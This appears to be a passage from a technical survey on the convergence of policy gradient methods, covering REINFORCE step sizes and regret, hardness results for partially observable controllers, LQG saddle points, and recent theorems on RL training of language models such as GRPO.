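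Zhang and colleagues call an episode bad if the length of the gradient exceeds a threshold of this kind. The sum of squared gradient lengths grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the share of bad episodes tends to zero. In the other episodes, the gap is at most proportional to λ. If the method runs in ever longer phases, with a smaller λ in each, the average gap over all episodes also tends to zero.

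Yuan and colleagues later obtained a sample count of ε⁻⁶ for this penalty with a constant step size and no phases. For an average gap of ε, λ must be of order ε, and the gradient may exceed the threshold in at most a fraction ε of updates. The average squared gradient must therefore be of order ε² × ε = ε³, which takes (ε³)⁻² = ε⁻⁶ samples by the ε⁻⁴ result.

*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* points out that the log-barrier results give no guarantee for the final policy, and describes the penalty as unstable in practice. Its replacement for the softmax, which is also tabular, has explicit polynomial sample bounds for the last iterate, even for the original cost without a penalty.

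### Convergence with any constant step size

All these results require small step sizes, because the descent inequality fails for large ones. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Small steps no more* that REINFORCE on a softmax bandit converges to the best action with probability one for every constant step size η > 0, if costs are bounded and no two actions have the same average cost.

Their argument counts draws instead of measuring descent:

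1. If the learner draws an action only finitely often, its score stays bounded. With probability one, its probabilities over all rounds then have a finite sum. Its score moves by at most a constant in the rounds when the learner draws it, and by at most a constant times its probability in all others.
2. The learner draws at least two actions infinitely often. If it drew only one, the probabilities of the others would have a finite sum, and the score of the favoured action would stay bounded too, because it moves in proportion to the probability left for the others. With all scores bounded, no probability could approach zero, and the learner would draw every action infinitely often, a contradiction.
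3. With two actions, the expected rise in the better action's score is ηΔπ₁π₂ per round, where Δ is the difference in cost. The sum of π₁π₂ diverges because the learner keeps drawing both actions. Accumulated noise grows only like the square root of this sum, up to logarithms, so progress wins, whatever the value of η.
4. With more actions, suppose the learner drew the best one only finitely often. Its score would be bounded by step 1. The worst of the actions drawn infinitely often would eventually cost more than the policy's average, so its score would be bounded above. The ratio of its probability to that of the best action could then not grow without limit, but it would have to, since one sum of probabilities diverges and the other does not. The learner therefore keeps drawing the best action, and the others lose out one at a time, starting with the worst.

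In *REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate*, Robertson, Chu and colleagues (2025) extended the result to finite-horizon MDPs. They first strengthened the bandit theorem by proving that the learner draws every action infinitely often and by allowing ties in average cost.

MDPs need both changes. In the chain with a distant saving, three of the four actions in each state have the same effect, so ties are built in. If the learner draws every action infinitely often, it also keeps returning to every state it can reach. In a finite-horizon problem, the last decision in each state is a bandit. Once the policy there is nearly optimal, the decision before it is nearly a bandit with fixed average costs, which suggests working backwards from the end. The bandit theorem concerns a softmax with a separate score for each action, and its natural counterpart in an MDP is a softmax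 table with a separate score for each action in each state. The proof relies on counting draws, so it gives no reason to expect the result for neural networks, where a draw in one state also changes the policy in others.

Lin and colleagues proved that sampled softmax policy gradient also converges with any constant step size when the policy uses linear features instead of a table, under conditions on the features. Their proof covers only bandits.

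### How long convergence can take

The theorem that covers any step size does not bound how long convergence takes. Mei and colleagues ran a four-action bandit ten times at each of several step sizes, for a million rounds per run. Every run converged with η = 1 and η = 10, but one remained far from the optimum with η = 100, and three did with η = 1,000. Earlier theory would have required η below 0.00007 for this problem. Step sizes that small therefore seem much smaller than necessary here, but very large ones risk staying at a poor action for a long time.

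Regret, the total extra cost over n rounds compared with always taking the best action, measures the effect of this risk. For two actions, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does stochastic gradient really succeed for bandits?*, found a sharp step-size threshold proportional to the difference in cost Δ. Regret grows only like log n on every problem when the step size is below this threshold, but can grow like a power of n when it is above.

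More actions make the problem harder. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a continuous-time version with two good actions, whose costs differ by a small Δ, and many bad ones, whose costs are 1 higher than the best. While the policy still often takes the bad actions, both good ones gain probability, and whichever is ahead gains faster. Unless η is very small, noise determines which one is ahead, and the method has often settled on the wrong one by the time the bad actions have nearly disappeared. Lattimore proved that the regret is then proportional to nΔ unless η is of order Δ², and that this requires the number of actions to grow only like log(n/Δ). With exact gradients and equal initial probabilities, the better action would always stay ahead.

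Lattimore's discrete-time paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), bounds the regret over n rounds with k actions by a constant times k log k log n/η when the learning rate η is sufficiently small. With ten actions, a smallest gap of 0.1, a largest gap of 1 and a million rounds, the theorem requires η to be at most about 0.000005. Even if the constant were 1, the bound would then be about 60 million, far above the largest possible regret of one million.

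*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds the same split between convergence and speed in continuous time. The policy converges with probability one for every fixed η if all average costs differ, but the paper's logarithmic regret bound requires a small η.

### Noise near the optimum

Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, examine problems with continuous states and actions. Their policies add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a feedback rule, and gradient descent adjusts both the rule and σ. For linear systems with quadratic costs, and for polynomial systems with polynomial feedback, Han and Yang calculate the noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) exactly instead of estimating it from sampled trajectories, which can take a prohibitive number of them.

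They find that the ratio typically rises as the policy approaches the optimum. For a linear system with a single decision, it grows like σ₀²/σ² when σ is much smaller than σ₀, the standard deviation of the initial state. The best policy has no noise because random deviations only add cost, so improving the policy drives σ towards zero and the ratio towards infinity. In their experiments, exact gradient descent approached a nearly deterministic policy, while sampled descent often failed to converge. With several decisions, the ratio can also grow exponentially with the number of steps if the feedback rule leaves the system unstable.

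A one-dimensional example shows where the noise comes from. The state x is 1 or −1, the action is u = −kx plus noise of standard deviation σ, and the cost is u² + (x + u)², so the best coefficient is k = 1/2. The score with respect to k is the noise times −x/σ², which is typically of size 1/σ. REINFORCE multiplies this score by a cost that does not shrink with σ. The table gives the NSR for k at fixed σ when the gradient is estimated from one run. The cruder estimator and the later-costs estimator are the same here because there is only one decision.

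| k | σ | NSR without a baseline | NSR with the average cost as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 214 | 4.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.1 | 19,800 | 252 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 16,900 | 2.0 |

At k = 0.6 and σ = 0.01, exact descent works with any step size η below 0.5, but one-run REINFORCE lowers the expected cost only if η is below 0.00003. The baseline removes most of the noise in this example, though the ratio still grows as k approaches 1/2 at fixed σ. Han and Yang analyse the estimator without a baseline, so their results do not establish how much noise affects practical variants.

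They also prove that if the variance grows at least as fast as 1/σ² near σ = 0, the next step can leave any fixed ball around zero with positive probability. The theorem gives no lower bound on that probability, and any unbounded noise would have the same property, so the scaling of the variance is stronger evidence of instability.

The same scaling affects the general sample counts. For a Gaussian policy, the constant G² in Yuan and colleagues' analysis is proportional to 1/σ², so their bounds hold for a fixed σ but grow without limit as σ goes to zero. For nonlinear systems and neural network policies, Han and Yang prove only an upper bound on the variance, so we cannot conclude from it that the noise is large.

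## Problems for which no guarantee exists

Researchers have proved that when a policy sees only part of the state, the objective can have bad stationary points and finding the best such policy is computationally hard. For deep networks of ordinary size, including language models, no one has proved either that training reaches the optimum or that it gets stuck on the problems people actually train on.

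### Blind controllers and hardness

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the controller receives only an observation that depends on the state. A memoryless policy chooses its action based on the latest observation alone. State aggregation has the same structure, where the observation is the group that contains the current state. The two-state problem is an extreme case with a blind controller, which receives no observation and uses the same action probabilities at every step.

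With more actions, a blind controller can get stuck at a policy that still randomizes. Suppose there are five actions, divided into a pair and a trio, and the state is the last action taken. A step costs 1/γ if the controller repeats its last action or switches groups, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.9 and a uniform initial state, the best blind policy spreads its probability evenly over the trio and costs 4.00. Spreading it evenly over the pair costs 5.89, because the controller repeats itself half the time instead of a third. But this policy is a strict local minimum, since moving a little probability to the trio adds more switches between groups than it removes repeats. Gradient descent ends there if it starts with more than 58% of the probability on the pair, evenly split within each group.

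Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, used this kind of cost to prove that finding the best blind controller is NP-hard. Take any graph in which every vertex has three neighbours, and let the actions be its vertices. A step costs 1/γ if the controller repeats its last action or moves to a neighbour of it. The total cost of a blind policy is then a constant plus 1/(1 − γ) times

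Σ_{a,b} π(a) M(a, b) π(b),

where M(a, b) is 1 if a and b are equal or neighbours and 0 otherwise. A classical theorem of Motzkin and Straus shows that the lowest value of this sum is 1/α, where α is the size of the largest set of vertices with no two of them neighbours. Computing α is a well-known NP-hard problem, even for these graphs.

The policy class in this proof is convex, because it consists of all probability vectors over the actions, and the one-step objective is linear. However, the class is not closed under policy improvement. If vanilla policy gradient reached the best blind policy in polynomial time on every problem, P would equal NP.

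For blind controllers, randomisation makes the problem hard. A deterministic blind controller repeats one action forever, so one can find the best by evaluating each action. If the controller receives observations, even finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-complete. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) extends the hardness to deterministic controllers with a fixed amount of memory. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best stationary policy only if P = NP.

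These are worst-case results, and some problems are easier. Vlassis and colleagues describe a special case in which the cost is concave in the blind policy's probabilities, so always taking some single action is optimal. Trying each action solves the problem, but policy gradient may still fail because a concave function can have local minima at several corners of the simplex.

### Several agents with separate views

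Cooperating agents who each see only part of the joint state face a similar restriction, and planning for them is in general even harder than for one agent. It is NEXP-complete, where NEXP is the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time. DeWeese and Qu give an example with two agents on a line, one moving among positions 1 to 3 and the other among positions 5 to 7. They earn a reward of 5 per step while they stay at positions 3 and 5, and 18 per step while they stay at positions 1 and 7. Leaving 3 and 5 incurs a penalty of 25, and leaving 1 and 7 incurs a penalty of 12. Each agent sees only its own position, except when they are at 3 and 5.

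With γ = 0.9, the best joint policy has a total cost of −152.2. The policy in which both agents go to the middle and stay there has a total cost of −41.7, and none of the 576 deterministic joint policies improves on it as a one-step deviation. The initial distribution gives equal probability to all nine joint states, so poor coverage does not cause this gap.

### Linear systems with noisy measurements

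Linear-quadratic control has a global guarantee when the controller observes the state. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the controller observes only a noisy linear measurement of the state, and the best controller must remember past measurements. *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (Zheng, Tang and Li, 2021) studies the cost as a function of such a controller's parameters.

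Zheng and colleagues consider a system with a one-dimensional state x, which changes at the rate x + u, plus noise, where u is the control. The controller has its own one-dimensional state ξ, which changes at the rate fξ + gy when the measurement is y, and it applies u = hξ. It stabilises the system only if f < −1 and gh < f, so g and h must have opposite signs. The set of stabilising controllers is therefore in two pieces, one with g > 0 and one with g < 0, and small descent steps cannot cross from one to the other. For example, (f, g, h) = (−2, 2, −2) and (−2, −2, 2) both stabilise the system, but their average, (−2, 0, 0), applies no control and so does not.

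This split is harmless because reversing the sign of ξ swaps the two pieces without changing the control, so each contains equally good controllers. Zheng and colleagues proved that in any number of dimensions there are at most two pieces, related in this way. The problem is worse for controllers without memory that act on the latest measurement, because their stabilising set can have exponentially many pieces.

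Stationary points are a more serious problem. Suppose the state now decays by itself, at the rate −x + u plus noise of intensity 10, the measurement noise has intensity 1, and the cost is the long-run average of 10x² + u². A controller with g = h = 0 does nothing and costs 50, while the best controller costs about 35.6. Changing g alone has no effect, because the control is still zero, and the same is true of h. The gradient is therefore zero for every f < 0. Near these points the cost is approximately

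50 + 50gh/(1 − f),

so it falls only if g and h both move away from zero, with opposite signs. Each of these points is a saddle.

Zheng and colleagues proved that every suboptimal stationary point has this kind of redundancy, meaning that some part of the internal state either does not respond to the measurements or does not affect the control. Any stationary point without it is therefore globally optimal, which gives an engineer a test to apply after training but no guarantee beforehand. *Escaping High-order Saddles in Policy Optimization for Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2022) notes that the cost is not gradient dominated and that plain policy gradient can get stuck around these saddles, and proposes a perturbed version to escape them.

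### Drawing a whole policy at a time

DeWeese and Qu's remedy for restricted classes changes how the controller randomises. The controller draws a policy from a probability distribution over the deterministic policies that the restriction allows, follows it for k steps, then draws again. In the two-state problem, these policies include "always left" and "always right". With k = 1, this is an ordinary random policy. With larger k, drawing "always right" commits the controller to going right for k steps, so the gradient includes the benefit of staying on the right.

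The gradient has the same form as in the policy gradient theorem. Let w_θ be the distribution over D, and V_k the expected total cost when the controller redraws every k steps. Then

∇V_k = 1/(1 − γᵏ) · E[ Q_k(s, δ) ∇log w_θ(δ) ],

where δ is a policy drawn from w_θ, Q_k(s, δ) is the cost of following δ for k steps from s and redrawing afterwards, and s is the state at a redraw, with the m-th later redraw discounted by γᵏᵐ.

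In the two-state problem, the slope at "always left" changes sign at k = 3:

| Steps between draws | Slope of the cost at "always left" | Bound on the gap at a stationary point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.80 | 64 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 51 |
| 3 | −1.05 | 41 |
| 10 | −3.84 | 8.6 |
| one draw per episode | −4.20 | 0 |

If the controller draws only once per episode, it follows "always right" throughout with probability θ, at a cost of 1.2, and "always left" otherwise, at a cost of 5.4. The expected cost is therefore linear:

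θ · 1.2 + (1 − θ) · 5.4 = 5.4 − 4.2θ.

The hump in the cost is gone. At θ = 1/2 the cost is 3.3, compared with 6.3 when the controller redraws at every step. The controller still cannot observe the state, but it stores the outcome of its draw, and that one bit of memory keeps it from switching back and forth.

### Why the gap shrinks with k

The last column of the table comes from DeWeese and Qu's main theorem. If costs lie between −g and g, and the weights on the policies in D are the parameters, every stationary point of V_k satisfies

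E[V(δ)] − V(δ⋆) ≤ 8γᵏg/(1 − γ),

where δ is a single draw that the controller follows forever and δ⋆ is the best policy in D.

The proof looks at the slope of V_k in the direction of δ⋆. This slope is 1/(1 − γᵏ) times the average, over the states at redraws, of the cost of following δ⋆ for k steps and then redrawing, minus the current cost. Two approximations turn this into the gap:

1. Following δ⋆ for k steps differs from following it forever only in costs after step k, which changes the total by at most 2γᵏg/(1 − γ).
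2. The first draw happens in the initial state and has weight 1 − γᵏ in the average. Replacing all the other states by the initial one changes the result by at most 4γᵏg/(1 − γ).

At a stationary point the slope cannot be negative, so V_k exceeds V(δ⋆) by at most the sum of these errors, 6γᵏg/(1 − γ). Following the drawn policy forever instead of redrawing adds 2γᵏg/(1 − γ). The theorem needs no coverage ratio because, in the second step, nearly all the weight is on the initial state when k is large.

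The same inequality gives a convergence rate, even though V_k need not be convex. The textbook proof for smooth convex functions uses convexity only to bound the gap to the minimum by the slope towards it, and the inequality provides that bound up to the error. If V_k is β-smooth, projected gradient descent with step size 1/β comes within 8γᵏg/(1 − γ) + β‖w⋆ − w₀‖²/(2T) of the best policy in D after T steps, where w₀ is the initial distribution over D and w⋆ puts all its weight on δ⋆.

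The bound on k is conservative. In the two-state problem, it falls below the true gap of 4.2 only at k = 14, although k = 3 is enough. In the problem with two agents on a line, the middle position stops being a trap at k = 7. With γ = 0.99 and costs up to 2, reducing the bound to 1 requires k = 735.

### What the k-step method costs

The set of all distributions over D is convex, so enlarging the policy class to this set restores the convexity assumption of the 2019 theorem. However, the method then needs one weight for each policy in D. With 4 actions and 10 possible observations, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic memoryless policies. With 20 observations there are about 10¹². The gradient requires Q_k for each policy, and estimating each Q_k takes a k-step simulation even when the dynamics are deterministic and the value function is known. As k grows, the method comes close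 to evaluating every policy in D separately and keeping the best. The 1/T rate is compatible with NP-hardness because T is the number of gradient steps, and each step can take exponentially long.

DeWeese and Qu suggest representing the distribution with a diffusion model. But their theorem assumes that every distribution over D is available, and a model with fewer parameters could not represent them all.

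The guarantee is also relative to the best deterministic policy in D, and in some restricted problems a stochastic policy does better. In the three-state problem that Sherman and colleagues describe, where repeating an action incurs a cost of 1, choosing at random at every step gives a cost of 24.9 at γ = 0.99. Drawing one policy per episode gives a cost of 49.7 whatever the probabilities, because the controller then repeats its action every time. For large k, the method loses the benefit of randomising in exchange for a simple optimisation landscape.

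For k > 1 this is no longer vanilla policy gradient. It descends a different cost function, and the controller behaves differently while it learns.

### Deep networks of practical size

The existing theorems do not cover a policy that is a deep network of practical width when every episode starts from the same state. The theorems for wide networks require far more neurons than anyone could train, the guarantees for Fisher-non-degenerate policy classes exclude most large networks, and a fixed starting state does not ensure state coverage.

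No theorem can guarantee global optimality for all networks and all problems, because a network that receives only part of the state is a memoryless policy, and the hardness results apply to such policies. The open question is whether the problems people train on have some extra property that rules out bad stationary points or makes them rare. In their experiments, Sherman and colleagues found possible local optima on simplified arcade games but none on small control tasks.

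### Language models as policies

The same question arises on a larger scale for language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives a question, writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gets a reward of 1 if a program marks the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The cost is −J, where J is the success rate. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the main algorithms as modifications of REINFORCE for this objective. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a learned value function and limits the size of each policy change. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the learned value function and instead samples several responses to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard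 deviation of the rewards.

Most assumptions of the theorems fail here, or are beyond checking:

- The policy class is not convex, as is usual for neural networks.
- Closure would require one set of weights to pick the best next token after every possible text. With 100,000 tokens and responses of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ such texts.
- The Fisher matrix is singular at every θ. In a transformer, the standard architecture, an attention head multiplies a query by a key, so doubling its query weights and halving its key weights leaves the policy unchanged.
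- The scores are not linear in fixed features. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), whose guarantee covers log-linear policies over finitely many responses, lists large autoregressive models as outside its scope.

Coverage is less of a problem because the model is pretrained. One optimal policy is the model's own behaviour conditional on a correct answer. If the model answers correctly with probability J, a text that it writes with probability x has probability at most x/J under this optimal policy, so the coverage ratio is at most 1/J. For a question that the model answers correctly once in a thousand tries, the ratio is at most 1,000, however many possible responses there are. If the model never answers correctly, REINFORCE has no reward to learn from.

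### Recent theorems for language-model training

No theorem from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that REINFORCE-style training of a transformer reaches the highest possible success rate without assuming, in effect, that training does not get stuck. Several theorems give weaker guarantees.

Some proofs bound only the gradient. The proof for GRPO in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026), which covers models that also process images, relies on smoothness and bounded variance. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses REINFORCE and GRPO for log-linear policies. It assumes that each of n questions has exactly one correct answer, that the features of different questions are orthogonal, and that each update uses the exact gradient for one random question. After T steps of REINFORCE, the smallest expected squared gradient for a question is at most 2nX²/T,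 where X bounds the size of the feature matrices. For GRPO, this bound is multiplied by 5/2 times the average standard deviation of the reward, so it is smaller if that average is below 0.4.

Ge and colleagues aim only for stationary points because policy gradient with linear features can fail to reach the optimum. A small gradient is therefore weak evidence of success in this setting. They also show that the gradient for a question is at most 2J(1 − J)X, where J is the probability of a correct answer, so a model that answers correctly once in a thousand tries has a gradient below 0.002X. With 1,000 questions, the REINFORCE bound takes about 500 million steps to fall to that level.

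Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, bound the success rate itself. For a single question, let g⁺ be the average of ∇log π_θ over correct responses and g⁻ its average over incorrect ones. Then

∇J = J(1 − J)(g⁺ − g⁻),

so g⁺ − g⁻, which they call the gradient gap, is the gradient of the log-odds log(J/(1 − J)). Their theorem covers any update direction. For vanilla policy gradient with exact gradients and step size α, it takes the form

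J_K ≥ J₀/(J₀ + (1 − J₀)e^{−M/2}), where M = Σ_k αJ_k(1 − J_k)‖g⁺ − g⁻‖²,

J_k is the success rate after k updates and the sum runs over the first K updates. If J₀ is 20%, M = 12 is enough for a success rate of 99%. The assumptions are:

- ∇log π_θ of a whole response has length at most G and changes with θ at a rate of at most L. For a transformer, this holds if the weights stay in a bounded region.
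- The initial success rate J₀ is positive.
- The step size is small enough. For exact vanilla gradients, α ≤ 2/(L + 8G²) suffices.

Convergence to a success rate of 1 also requires M to grow without limit. This condition is hard to meet because M stops growing at a bad stationary point, where the gradient gap is zero.

The following example satisfies every assumption except this one. Suppose a question has 301 responses, and the probability of each is proportional to e^{θx}, where x is its single feature. One correct response has x = 2, 100 wrong ones have x = 1, 100 correct ones have x = 0 and 100 wrong ones have x = −1. The success rate tends to 1 as θ grows, but gradient ascent from θ = 0 stops at θ ≈ 0.02 with a success rate of 0.336, because raising θ further initially shifts too much probability to the wrong responses with x = 1. At θ = 3 the success rate is only 0.20.

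Suk and Duan's results on step sizes are more informative. They construct a problem in which every update points in a good direction, but too large a constant step size makes the success rate J fall at every step towards zero. A version of the theorem for individual tokens allows steps proportional to 1 − J as J approaches 1, while GRPO's normalisation makes them proportional to √(J(1 − J)). Relative to the allowed size, GRPO's step is about ten times larger at a success rate of 99% than at 50%. Suk and Duan suggest this as a reason training often levels off below 100%. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems, and the estimated value of M was related to accuracy much as the theorem predicts. This supports the formula but does not show that M would keep growing.

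The paper's main theorem covers one question at a time. An appendix extends the setting to many questions, where an update that suits some may suit others poorly. The blind controller gets stuck because of the same conflict, which comes from sharing parameters.

### Agents that work in several turns

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) state the strongest conclusion in *RTPO*, which covers language-model agents that alternate between writing and using tools. Their method trains the last turn first, freezes it, and works backwards. The theorem assumes finitely many states and responses, bounded rewards, decreasing step sizes, enough exploration in every turn, and later turns that stay fixed. Each turn then becomes a single decision with a stable target, and the policies converge to a solution that is optimal turn by turn. That solution is globally optimal if the policy class can represent any feasible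 policy for the whole interaction.

These assumptions fit a tabular setting with a separate policy for each turn. When a single network produces every turn, training an earlier turn changes the weights that also produce the later ones, so the later turns do not stay fixed, even if their tokens contribute no gradient. The theorem also treats each turn as a Q-learning problem and does not analyse gradient steps on shared weights.

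The same paper points out that many agents work from shortened or summarised histories. If two histories shorten to the same text, the agent must act the same way after both, so the best policy it can express may be worse than the best policy with the full history. Such an agent follows a memoryless policy in a partially observed problem, so the bad stationary points of the blind controller can also arise in language-model training.
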